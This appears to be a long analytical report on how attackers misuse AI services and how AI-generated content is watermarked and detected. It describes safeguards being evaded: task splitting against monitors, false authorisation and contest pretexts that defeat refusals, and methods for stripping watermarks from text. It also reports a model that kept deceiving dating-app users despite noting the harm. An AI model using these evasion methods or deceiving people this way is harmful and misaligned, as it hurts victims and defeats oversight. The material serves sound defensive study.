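| Hephaestus, a toolkit for automated break-ins | Showed little or no resistance | Several successful break-ins, mostly in Southeast Asia |

Hephaestus is the clearest real example of task splitting. Its makers divided an attack among more than a dozen specialised agents, gave none of them the whole objective, and worded the instructions neutrally. Brown and colleagues had predicted from their experiments that this would work against a monitor that reads each stream separately.

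Talos's cases are more mixed than its conclusion suggests. One Brazilian operator's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation. In other sessions, the same operator got help with password attacks by briefly claiming ownership. The models often demanded proof of permission from some apparent novices who wanted to break into companies for bounty money. This inconsistency weakens refusals as a defence, because an attacker can start another session.

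The study also includes a researcher who seems to have been doing honest work. This person gave the assistant a list of systems that a real bounty programme had authorised, told it which systems to leave alone, and collected more than 40 findings for submission. A guardrail that rejected every mention of a bug bounty would have blocked this researcher along with the criminals.

The findings are compatible with those of Campbell and colleagues, who found that models refused more often when users stated their authorisation, because the models in that study still answered 78% of the prompts containing such a statement. A claim of permission can make refusal more likely on average and still work most of the time, particularly for someone who keeps trying.

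These logs contain more evidence about the models' own refusals than about prompt screens or traffic monitoring. The resistance Talos describes is usually the model's objections in its replies, whereas a prompt screen would have blocked the request or cut off the reply. If a provider later closed the account, the log on the criminal's machine might just end. The collection also over-represents cases where safeguards failed, because someone stopped on the first day would have no botnet or stolen database to leave behind, and researchers would have less reason to notice them.

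More careful attackers also get away with simple tricks. *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* (Joyce, 2025) describes Google's experience with the same trick. An attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already broken into, and Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest and got useful help. They kept using this pretext for several weeks, for phishing and other attacks, before Google disabled their accounts and other assets.

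### Intrusions that providers found late

Anthropic disclosed the best-known case in November 2025. A group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to carry out most of the work in an espionage campaign. The operators posed as a security firm doing authorised tests and divided the work into tasks that looked innocent. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating it and closing accounts. By then the group had targeted roughly thirty organisations and broken into a few of them.

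By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that this way of working had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. One Russian-speaking operation, which Anthropic connects to the espionage group Midnight Blizzard, used Claude to build its tools, run parts of its break-ins and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-parts makers and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. When security software detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected.

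Anthropic says that it disrupted the operation, but doesn't say when the operation began or how it was detected. We therefore can't calculate how long the operation ran before it was disrupted, but the list of stolen material shows that it ran long enough to cause harm.

Stolen API keys pose a particular problem for traffic monitoring. An API key is a password that lets a program use a customer's account. Criminals affiliated with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole one from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys in a month-long campaign against European political groups, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners.

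Methods for linking accounts work poorly here because the accounts belong to unrelated, genuine customers with their own payment cards and long histories of honest use. A provider would do better to compare each account's activity with its own past, since a firm that normally summarises invoices has no obvious reason to start scanning foreign websites. The firm may notice the misuse before the provider does, when it gets the bill.

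In other cases, the harm wasn't visible in any single exchange. A Chinese app studio used Claude to impersonate people on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play service. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

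Misuse can also happen too fast for monitoring to stop it. One customer of a reseller took about an hour to draft a research proposal with Opus 5 on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the work, which could help someone weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous. Anthropic could link the reseller's account to a network it had already banned, but the account was serving more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days.

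Google has an advantage in such cases because it also tracks attacks outside its own AI service. Its February 2026 report describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those accounts. This was good evidence of what the searches were for, but it came only after the phishing had started. The safeguards worked better against another group, based in China, which used Gemini several days a week, triggered its safety systems, and failed to get the forbidden tools it asked for.

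Google said in that report that it had not yet seen attackers use autonomous agents from the underground market. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers as increasingly moving from basic prompting to frameworks of many autonomous agents. Anthropic had disclosed its first such campaign a year earlier. Each company mainly sees misuse of its own service, so if one company hasn't observed something, that is weak evidence that it isn't happening.

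### Who gets caught

Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel misuse it found, rather than typical examples. It doesn't say how many cases it left out, or how many accounts it investigated and cleared. Readers therefore can't use the reports to estimate how common misuse is, how quickly Anthropic usually finds it, or how often it closes an innocent customer's account.

Companies also benefit from appearing vigilant, but the reports contain admissions that reflect badly on the company, such as the month of attacks using stolen keys and the virus proposal that got past the classifiers. These admissions deserve more trust than claims that a company disrupted an operation, which could mean anything from preventing a break-in to closing an account after the data had been stolen.

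Public reports of misuse depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. Talos had its logs because criminals left them exposed. Google says it was able to act against several state-backed groups because they failed to cover their tracks, and Anthropic traced Moonshot partly through metadata that matched its staff's public profiles. An attacker who avoided such errors would be missing from all three accounts.

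Researchers could estimate how many campaigns a provider misses by comparing its findings with those of outsiders. Suppose outside researchers discover 20 campaigns, 6 of which the provider had already found. That suggests the provider finds about 30% of campaigns. If it knows of 60 in total, there may be about 60 / 0.30 = 200. Ecologists estimate fish populations this way, by marking some fish and counting how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

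The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, which they probably aren't. Careless attackers are easier for everyone to find, so the overlap would be too large and the true detection rate would be lower than 30%. Even an estimate that is too high would be more informative than another list of successes. Researchers such as Talos would only have to give providers the accounts they find, and both sides would have to publish the overlap. Talos reports no such comparison.

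## How watermarks are embedded and detected

Watermarks are meant to help a teacher, newspaper or website tell where content came from when they have only the content itself. Text watermarks use the randomness in how language models generate text.

### Steering a random choice

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, a probability of coming next. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. After "The soup was too", it might write "hot" 60% of the time and "salty" 40%. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers.

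A language model uses random numbers to pick each token, and normally they can come from any source. A watermarking system instead calculates them from a secret key and the last few tokens, using a pseudorandom function. The function always gives the same output for the same input, but the output looks random to anyone without the key. Anthropic compares this to a game in which the digits of pi replace dice rolls. The players can't tell the difference, but someone who knows pi can check afterwards whether the moves match its digits.

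A detector recalculates the numbers from the text and the key, then measures how well the tokens fit them. It doesn't need the prompt or the model. The three best-known text schemes differ mainly in how they use the numbers to choose a token.

### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the simplest of the three. It repeats these steps for every token:

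1. The model calculates a raw score for each token in the vocabulary.
2. The software turns the previous token into a seed, a starting number for a random-number generator. The private version of the scheme also uses a secret key here.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a red list.
4. The software adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token.
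5. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token.

Adding δ multiplies a green token's weight by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If "hot" and "salty" are equally likely and only "salty" is green, the probability of "salty" rises from 50% to 88%. If the model assigns "hot" a probability of 99%, that falls to about 93% when "hot" is red and every alternative is green. A stricter version of the scheme bans red tokens, which could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

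The detector counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

Here *T* is the number of tokens tested, *g* is the number that are green, and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Someone who writes without regard to the lists will use about γ*T* green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation of that count, so *z* measures how many standard deviations *g* is above γ*T*.

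Suppose a text has 200 tokens, γ is 0.5, and 140 of the tokens are green. About 100 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. The score is therefore 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. About one text in 130 million would have 140 or more green tokens by chance.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when *z* is above 4, which happens by chance in about 3 of every 100,000 texts without a watermark. That is strict enough for a single disputed essay, but a website that tested 10 million human-written posts would wrongly flag about 300 of them.

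In their experiments on 200-token texts, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2, the test caught 98.4% of the marked texts and flagged none of the human-written ones. About 500 texts are far too few to confirm a false-alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, so that figure comes from a calculation that treats each token as a separate coin toss. Repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography gains a green token every time the name appears. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of words only once.

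A larger δ makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the writing more. The test detected 76.7% of watermarked texts at a δ of 1 and 99.6% at a δ of 5.

The changes don't cancel out over many keys, either. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, δ is 2, and each token is equally likely to be green or red. The first token's probability rises to 98.5% if it alone is green, falls to 55% if only the other is green, and otherwise stays at 90%. The average is 83%, so the less likely token appears about 17% of the time instead of 10%.

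### The keyed random draw

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised a scheme without this side effect while working at OpenAI. He explains in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that the scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random draw.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give the details. For each candidate token *v*, the key and the last few tokens produce a number *R*ᵥ between 0 and 1. If the model gives that token the probability *p*ᵥ, the software picks the token with the largest value of

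*R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ)

Suppose "hot" has a probability of 0.7 and the number 0.6, while "salty" has a probability of 0.3 and the number 0.9. Their values are 0.48 and 0.70, so the software writes "salty". An unlikely word needs a very high number to be chosen. If the number for "salty" had been 0.7, its value would have been 0.30 and the software would have written "hot".

Averaged over keys, this rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigned it. The token with the largest *R*ᵥ^(1/*p*ᵥ) is the one with the smallest −ln(*R*ᵥ)/*p*ᵥ. When *R*ᵥ is random, that quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate *p*ᵥ. If two events have rates of 0.7 and 0.3, the one with the higher rate happens first 70% of the time, which is the probability the model assigned to "hot".

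To detect the mark, the software looks up the number *R*ₜ that belongs to each token in the text and calculates

*S* = −Σ ln(1 − *R*ₜ)

In unmarked text, each term averages 1, so 200 tokens give a total of about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high numbers. If every token were a choice between two equally likely words, the software would always choose the one with the higher number. Each term would then average 1.5, and the total would be about 300, which is 7 standard deviations above the unmarked total.

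Sander and colleagues at Meta checked the false-alarm rate on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages. The measured rate closely matched the theory down to thresholds of about one in 10,000. A sample that large gives the theory much better support than a few hundred texts can.

However, a fixed key removes the randomness, so the same prompt always gets the same answer, and a repeated phrase can send the model into a loop. TextSeal, Meta's version, switches at random between two keys, and its detector scores the text with both.

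### The tournament

Google's SynthID-Text keeps some ordinary randomness. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a knockout tournament among candidate tokens. With three rounds, it works like this:

1. The software turns the key and the last four tokens into a seed.
2. It draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities. The same token can appear more than once.
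3. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1 for each round.
4. The software pairs the candidates at random. A token with a 1 beats a token with a 0, and a random draw settles ties.
5. The winners go through two more rounds, each with new 0s and 1s, and the last one left becomes the next token.

A single round shows why this leaves the average probabilities unchanged. Suppose "hot" has a probability of 60% and "salty" 40%. If only "hot" has a 1, it wins unless both candidates are "salty", so its probability rises to 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If only "salty" has a 1, "hot" wins only when both candidates are "hot", so its probability falls to 0.6², or 36%. If the two words have the same value, the probability of "hot" stays at 60%. The first two cases are equally likely, so their average is also 60%.

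*Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the general rule. A token with probability *p* and value *b* (0 or 1) leaves the round with probability

*p* × (1 + *b* − *r*)

where *r* is the combined probability of all tokens with a 1. Software can apply this rule round after round without drawing any candidates. That matters because Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments, and a literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates for every token.

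The detector averages the 0s and 1s assigned to the tokens in the text. Unmarked text averages about 0.5. A text of 200 tokens and 30 rounds has 6,000 values, so if they behave like separate coin tosses, the standard deviation of the average is about 0.0065. An average of 0.53 would then be 4.6 standard deviations above 0.5. Later rounds add less evidence than early ones, because earlier rounds may already have turned a 60–40 choice into an 84–16 choice.

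| Scheme | What the key gives each token | Effect on average probabilities | What the detector calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | A colour, green or red | Changes them | The number of green tokens |
| Keyed draw | A number from 0 to 1 | None | A total that is larger when the numbers are high |
| Tournament, two candidates per match | A 0 or 1 for each round | None | The average of the 0s and 1s |

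Google can also let more than two candidates compete in each match, which strengthens the mark but changes the average probabilities. It adopted the two-candidate version for Gemini after a live trial. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude.

The developers disagree about which scheme is easiest to detect, and each found that its own did best. Dathathri and colleagues at Google found that SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the keyed draw, especially on more predictable text. Sander and colleagues at Meta found that TextSeal was easier to detect than SynthID-Text. Meta's main comparison used a 10-round tournament and a simpler scoring method than Google's best, so it doesn't overturn Google's result.

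### Short and predictable text

With any of these schemes, evidence of a watermark builds up slowly as the text gets longer. If γ is 0.5 and 70% of the tokens are green, a short text gives only a hint of a watermark, while a long one makes it nearly certain.

| Tokens | Green tokens | *z* | How often chance would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 | 1 text in 17 |
| 50 | 35 | 2.8 | 1 in 300 |
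| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | 1 in 130 million |

Long texts can also carry little signal, because a watermark can affect only the tokens where the model had a real choice. After "25 December is Christmas", almost any writer would put "Day". A line of code that adds up a list of numbers has similarly few acceptable forms. Lattimore proves in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (2026) that if every token is certain, no watermark can preserve the model's probabilities. The green list could force a different token, but that might make the date wrong or stop the program from running.

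Suppose only 40 of a text's 200 tokens involve a real choice, and the green list makes 88% of those green. Those 40 contribute about 35 green tokens and the other 160 contribute about 80 by chance, for a total of 115 and a *z* of only 2.1. With the keyed draw, if the model gives one token a 99% probability at every step, the expected total score for 200 tokens rises from 200 to about 210, an increase of less than one standard deviation.

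Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the same pattern in real output. Two passages of free prose scored about 12 and 13. A hockey report full of dates and times scored 2.4, and a passage the model had apparently memorised scored −1.1.

Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives an invented 55-word example in which only eight words could easily have been different. In the watermarked version, seven of those eight match the key. Unmarked text would match on at least seven about once in 28 tries, so this result is poor evidence that a paragraph is watermarked.

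This limit affects some kinds of misuse more than others. A propaganda campaign needs pages of prose that can be worded in many ways, which suits a watermark well. Working exploit code allows less variation, and a short phishing message may not contain enough tokens. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain about the next token, so the problem could grow.

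Detectors can make better use of a weak signal. TextSeal uses a small language model to estimate how predictable each token was, and gives predictable tokens less weight. In Meta's tests, this weighting changed the typical result from odds of about 1 in 60,000 to about 1 in 1.6 million.

TextSeal can also search for watermarked passages within a longer document. When Sander and colleagues inserted 400 watermarked tokens into human writing, a test of the whole document stopped detecting the watermark once the document passed about 4,000 tokens. The search still found it in a 12,000-token document, but failed on an 8,000-token document when they split the watermarked text into five pieces.

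### Images, audio and video

An image has much more room for a watermark than a short text does. A picture of a million pixels has three million colour values that software can adjust slightly, while a 200-token text has at most 200 token choices.

Many image watermarks use two neural networks that developers train together. The encoder hides a short message, such as 48 zeros and ones, in an image by making tiny changes to its pixels. The decoder tries to recover the message. During training, software crops, blurs or compresses the image before the decoder receives it. The training penalises both visible changes and recovery errors, so the encoder learns to make changes that are hard to see and that survive ordinary handling.

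The detector can then run nearly the same test as for a green list. If the decoder's output on unmarked images behaved like coin tosses, at least 41 of the 48 digits would match the provider's message about once in three million images. But the output of a trained network may not behave like that, so the developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on many unmarked images.

A provider can add a watermark to a finished image with an encoder, or set the mark before the image exists. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes image watermarking in general as the first method. The second method can be used with a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The provider uses a secret key to set a pattern in the starting noise. Detection software runs the process backwards to estimate the starting noise,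 then looks for the pattern.

This method makes the mark part of the image's overall layout instead of adding it to the surface. But the detector needs the diffusion model or something close to it, and uses much more computing power than a decoder. The two methods also give different evidence. An encoder can mark an ordinary photograph, so its mark shows that someone ran the encoder, while a pattern in the starting noise suggests that a diffusion process generated the image.

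Audio systems usually have an encoder and decoder too. The encoder adds a signal too faint for listeners to notice. A decoder that scores each fraction of a second can locate one synthetic sentence in a real recording. For video, software can mark many frames and combine the evidence from them, which helps when compression damages some frames or an editor removes others. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) explains that Google also uses the name SynthID for its video watermark.

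### Metadata, logs and style detectors

Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to a file. It can show which tool made the file and when, and the signature reveals any later change to the record. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text and adds Content Credentials, provenance metadata that follows the C2PA industry standard, to files where Claude supports them. Metadata can give much more detail than a watermark, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot of an image or pastes a document's text elsewhere. A text watermark stays with the copied words and can survive some editing, although rewriting weakens it.

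A provider could instead keep a log of everything its models write and search it for the text in question. This works without altering the output, and Aaronson thinks it may be necessary in serious criminal cases. But anyone who can search the log might learn what other customers have been asking. A match also proves little when many people would write the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider has no text to search.

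Style detectors look for statistical differences between human and machine writing. They are the only one of these methods that doesn't require cooperation from whoever ran the model, so they can be used on text from an unmarked open-weight model. However, their results are guesses based on features that also appear in human writing. Dathathri and colleagues warn that they do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text and may wrongly flag non-native speakers' writing more often. They may also get worse as model output becomes more like human writing. Watermark detection instead relies on a secret key, which human writers can match only by chance.

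### What a positive result proves

A high score is good evidence that a particular company's model produced much of the wording, but not that anyone misused the model. A security notice that the shop's maintainer wrote with the model may contain the same watermark as the thief's forum post.

The ideas in a watermarked text may not have come from the model. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press office could end up watermarking its own press release by asking Claude to tidy, translate or format it. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code*, makes the same point about edited human writing. A school that bans AI-written essays but allows grammar help therefore couldn't punish a student on the watermark alone. It would have to look at drafts or ask the student to explain the work. An attacker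 may also be able to forge a watermark on text the model never wrote.

A negative result is even weaker evidence than a positive one, because the text may be short or predictable, someone may have rewritten it, or it may come from a model with no watermark. Lattimore's detector sensibly returns only "watermarked" or "unknown".

### Secret and public detection

Kirchenbauer and colleagues designed the green list to work in two modes, one of which is public. In public mode, anyone can run the detector, so a newspaper can check a text without asking the provider. But anyone who can calculate the lists can also see which words to replace to remove the mark, or which to choose to fake one.

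In private mode, the provider keeps the key and runs the detector itself. Outsiders have to trust the results, and the provider has to decide who may use the detector. Even a detector that gives only a score can help an attacker, who can change a few words, test the text again and repeat until the score drops. Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025) quotes Aaronson as favouring a simple website where people could paste text, and reports that OpenAI was wary because attackers could use it too. A provider can reduce this risk by limiting how often each person may use the detector and watching for repeated tests of similar texts.

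Using more of the preceding tokens to seed each green list makes the watermark harder to reverse-engineer but easier to damage through ordinary editing. If the list depends on only one previous token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion pairs to learn, and an attacker could plausibly learn many of the common ones. With three previous tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, but changing one token also disrupts the lists for the next three. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend using two or three previous tokens for the basic scheme.

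Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders even to confirm that a watermark exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key by checking whether particular contexts shifted the model's choice among a few words. Ten versions of a published test detected no watermark in the output of a Fable model that Anthropic says it watermarks. One possible reason is that the system does not mark output that follows a phrase already in the prompt, which is where the test looked.

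In a redesigned test, Fable's choices shifted substantially, while those of two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked barely shifted. Desyatirikov still recorded the result as inconclusive because Fable had refused 44% of the requests, with more refusals in some contexts than in others. After Anthropic listed one of those two models as marked, it showed a similar shift, so a watermark is the most likely explanation. But an unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift of about that size. Anyone with the key could instead have tested for a watermark by scoring a few long texts. According to *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026), most people still could not run that test on Claude's writing in November 2026.

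## Proofs and experiments on removing and forging watermarks

An attacker can remove a watermark without having the key or knowing whether the text is watermarked. Rewriting the text thoroughly may be enough. Computer scientists have proved that this works against every watermark under certain assumptions, so the dispute is about how well those assumptions fit real attackers.

### The impossibility argument

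Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish between weak and strong watermarks. A weak watermark survives a limited set of changes, such as copying and pasting or replacing a few words. A strong watermark survives anything that an attacker with limited computing power can do without making the output much worse. They prove that no watermark can be strong if three premises hold:

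1. The attacker can judge how good an answer is.
2. The attacker can make small random changes, and a reasonable share of them leave the answer at least as good.
3. A long series of such changes can turn any good answer into any other, and the result eventually stops depending on the answer it started from.

The attacker makes a small change, keeps it if the answer is still good enough, discards it otherwise, and repeats. This process is a random walk. By the third premise, a long enough walk ends at some good answer to the prompt that is unrelated to the original text and to the secret key. A detector flags such text only at its false-alarm rate, which must be low for the detector to be useful, so the final text will almost certainly pass as unmarked.

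The attacker only has to preserve the quality of the answer, not its meaning. A student with a watermarked essay, for example, could replace it with any essay that would get the same grade, even one that isn't a paraphrase.

The number of changes the attacker must try is proportional to the length of the walk divided by the share of changes that preserve quality. If the walk takes 1,000 accepted changes and half of all changes preserve quality, the attacker needs about 2,000 tries. In the simplest version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − *f*)/2, where *f* is the false-alarm rate. The probability is halved because this version assumes that the walk works only for answers of at least median quality. An extended version assumes that it works for nearly all answers, which brings the probability close to 1 − *f*.

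### Testing the premises

The second premise is the easiest to accept. A small language model can replace a few words in most prose without making it worse. Exceptions, such as the answer to a maths problem that has only one correct form, can't carry a watermark either.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the other two premises. To test the first, they collected human judgements on 795 edited texts and compared them with language models' judgements of which edits had made a text worse. The best model had an F1 of 77.4 out of 100. Over hundreds of steps, a judge that makes so many mistakes will let the text deteriorate or reject changes that the attacker needs.

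To test the third premise, Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt, edited one up to 1,000 times, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. In 4,555 tests, the first model was right 98.8% of the time, and stronger models resolved the rest. The walks had therefore not made the text independent of the original answer. The researchers doubt that some walks ever could, because turning the plot of *Star Wars* into that of *The Lord of the Rings* through small edits, for example, would probably produce some very bad stories along the way.

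This is good evidence against the third premise, but it doesn't show that watermarks survive. The premise is sufficient for the attack to work but not necessary. An edited story can lose every word choice that carried the watermark and still be easy to trace by its plot. In the same study, the attacks removed 26.1% of watermarks even though every text in the tracing test remained traceable.

The two groups also got different results when they ran the attack. Zhang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks on 200-token news passages. The average *z* for the green-list scheme fell from 6.2 to 1.6, far below the suggested threshold of 4, and GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly. Harel-Canada and colleagues tried seven kinds of edit on three watermarks and had people review a sample of the successes. The reviewers thought about 60% of those texts had become worse. Excluding such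 texts lowered the success rate from 26.1% to 10.5%.

The later study's evidence on quality is more convincing because it includes a human review, although that review used ten volunteers and at most 20 texts per combination. But the 10.5% figure is an average over effective and ineffective attacks, and an attacker would choose an effective one. The most effective kind of edit removed, without loss of quality, 23% of green-list watermarks and 49% of watermarks from a scheme that bases its mark on the meaning of the preceding text.

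Another objection is that the attack is slow. With one kind of edit, which paraphrased the whole document, each step took 213 seconds, so 100 steps would take about six hours. That would deter someone rewriting spam in bulk, but not someone with one important forgery. Zhang and colleagues concede that their attack is inefficient. They chose it because it works without any knowledge of the watermark, and an attack aimed at a particular scheme may be much more efficient.

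The theorem matters most for attackers whose own models are weak, because someone with an equally good unmarked model could write the text with that. In the 2023 experiments, the model making the edits was so much weaker than the watermarked one that GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked model's text in all 40 comparisons. Today's attackers can use open-weight models that write good prose, so they may not need a watermarked model to write a propaganda post.

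Zhang and colleagues expect more capable models to help attackers further. In their thought experiment, a user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition to a prompt, so strict that only one good answer meets it. A model that could meet this condition would have no choice of wording, and so no way to embed a watermark. They noted that models in 2023 couldn't meet such conditions.

### Undetectable but removable

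Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, constructed a watermark and proved that, without the key, no efficient program can tell the watermarked model from the original, even after sending it many prompts of its own choosing. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

The schemes in the previous section don't meet this standard. They seed each choice with the last few tokens, so a person who gets the model to repeat the same few tokens many times can notice that it keeps favouring the same next words. Christ and colleagues' scheme avoids this repetition. The model writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness while the software measures how much randomness has been used. Once the opening is random enough that it will almost certainly never recur, the software combines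 it with the key to steer the rest of the answer. The detector tries each point where the opening could have ended and checks whether the text after it fits the key.

The key holder can reliably detect the watermark only if generating the text involved enough randomness. The amount required grows with the square root of the text's length, while the randomness in ordinary prose grows roughly in proportion to its length, so a long enough text will contain enough.

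The two results are compatible because they concern different abilities. Christ and colleagues limit what an attacker can learn about the watermark, while Zhang and colleagues' attacker can remove it without learning anything about it.

Christ and colleagues prove that undetectable watermarks can be removed when a service lets users dictate how a reply begins. A user can then generate a text one token at a time, with a separate request for each token. One token can't carry an undetectable watermark, so the finished text has none. A 200-token text takes 200 requests, which is expensive but not prohibitively so.

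In practice, outsiders can detect the best-known watermarking schemes. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich, presents cheap tests for the three most popular families. The researchers later applied these tests to Google's scheme, SynthID-Text. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) report that one of the tests consistently detected the watermark on a model they ran themselves.

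### How rewriting and mixing weaken the signal

The green-list example from the previous section shows what partial rewriting does. The original text had 200 tokens, 70% of them green, and a *z* of 5.7. Suppose a rewrite lowers the green share to 57.5%. The text now has 115 green tokens where chance would give 100, so

*z* = 15 / 7.07 ≈ 2.1

which is well below the threshold of 4. If *s* is the green share and half of the vocabulary is green, reaching a *z* of 4 takes 4 / (*s* − 0.5)² tokens. At 70% green this is 100 tokens, and at 57.5% it is about 710. The rewrite has removed a little over 60% of the excess of green tokens, but the detector needs seven times as much text.

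A provider could still catch someone who rewrites a long report if the share stays above 50%. If it falls to 50%, no amount of text is enough to detect the watermark. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, *z* kept rising with length for untouched text but levelled off for attacked text.

Unlike rewriting, mixing in other text leaves the watermarked passage intact, but it still weakens the signal. If someone adds 2,000 unmarked tokens to the original 200, the excess is still 40 green tokens, but chance variation over 2,200 tokens is larger, so *z* falls to 1.7. A detector that searches for marked passages, like Meta's, can recover much of this loss, but it can't recover what rewriting removes.

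### Tests on SynthID-Text

In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Google's scheme on a small open model, using 200 watermarked and 200 unwatermarked texts of 200 tokens each.

| Change to the marked text | What the attacker needs | Marked texts caught | Unmarked texts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
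| Swapping up to 70% of words for synonyms | A dictionary and a small model | 82% | 3.5% | 0.88 |
| Light paraphrase with some reordering | A paraphrasing model | 89.5% | 23% | 0.84 |
| Translation into Chinese and back | A translation model | 67.5% | 22.5% | 0.71 |
| Adding ten times as much other text | Other text | 99.5% | 53% | 0.79 |

The detection rates are inflated because Han and colleagues chose a new threshold after each attack to get the highest F1. For mixed text, the best threshold flagged more than half of the unmarked texts, too many for any school or newspaper to accept, though the paper elsewhere gives 43.5% for the same test. A detector that flagged every text would have an F1 of 0.67 on this set, so the detector is close to useless after translation, when its F1 is 0.71.

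The damage from translation depended on the software and the language. Detection F1 was 0.82 after translation through Japanese, compared with 0.71 through Chinese. In tests of a modified watermark, Google Translate did much less damage than a smaller multilingual model. This is mildly encouraging, since a careful attacker would prefer Google's better translation.

Jovanović and colleagues ran a stricter and more realistic test on longer texts of about 1,000 tokens. They fixed the false-alarm rate at one in 1,000 and counted a removal as successful only if the rewritten text was a good paraphrase. An off-the-shelf paraphraser, used without any information about the watermark, removed SynthID-Text more than 90% of the time. It had removed two older green-list watermarks only 2% and 26% of the time.

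They attribute most of this difference to the number of previous tokens that seed each choice, which is four in SynthID-Text. A token still counts as evidence only if it and its seeding tokens are all unchanged. If a rewrite changes one token in five at random, this happens 64% of the time (0.8²) with one seeding token, but only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) with four.

So the thief who posts a model's security analysis on a forum could probably remove this watermark by passing the text once through an open-weight model, which takes minutes and almost no skill. Removing the more robust green-list watermarks took more work because the attacker first had to collect watermarked answers with 30,000 queries and learn from them which tokens the watermark makes more likely. After that, the success rates rose to 90% and 85%. A provider that monitors its traffic might notice that many queries.

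Uchendu (2026) compared six watermarks with two style detectors in *Synthetic Text Detection in the Age of Large Language Models*, an industry-track paper at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. The tests covered three methods of disguising text and six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model. The style detectors did better on short texts, so a website that checks short posts may get more from a style detector, despite its problems with false accusations. The watermarks held up better when the attacker replaced individual words, which fits Han and colleagues' finding that synonyms did the least damage.

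SynthID-Text's detector also has a weakness in how it adds up the evidence. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Omidi, Dong and Wang prove that the plain average of the 0s and 1s becomes less reliable as the tournament gets more rounds. They use this to design an attack that they report breaks the system completely without access to its inner workings.

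For example, if a 200-token text averages 0.55 over the first ten rounds, it is about 4.5 standard deviations above chance. If another 20 rounds add no signal, the overall average falls to 0.517, only 2.6 standard deviations above chance. The remedy is to give later rounds less weight. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) notes that Google's scheme already has a weighted average for this reason, so the finding mainly matters to anyone who uses the unweighted average. Jovanović and colleagues used the weighted version, and paraphrasing still defeated it.

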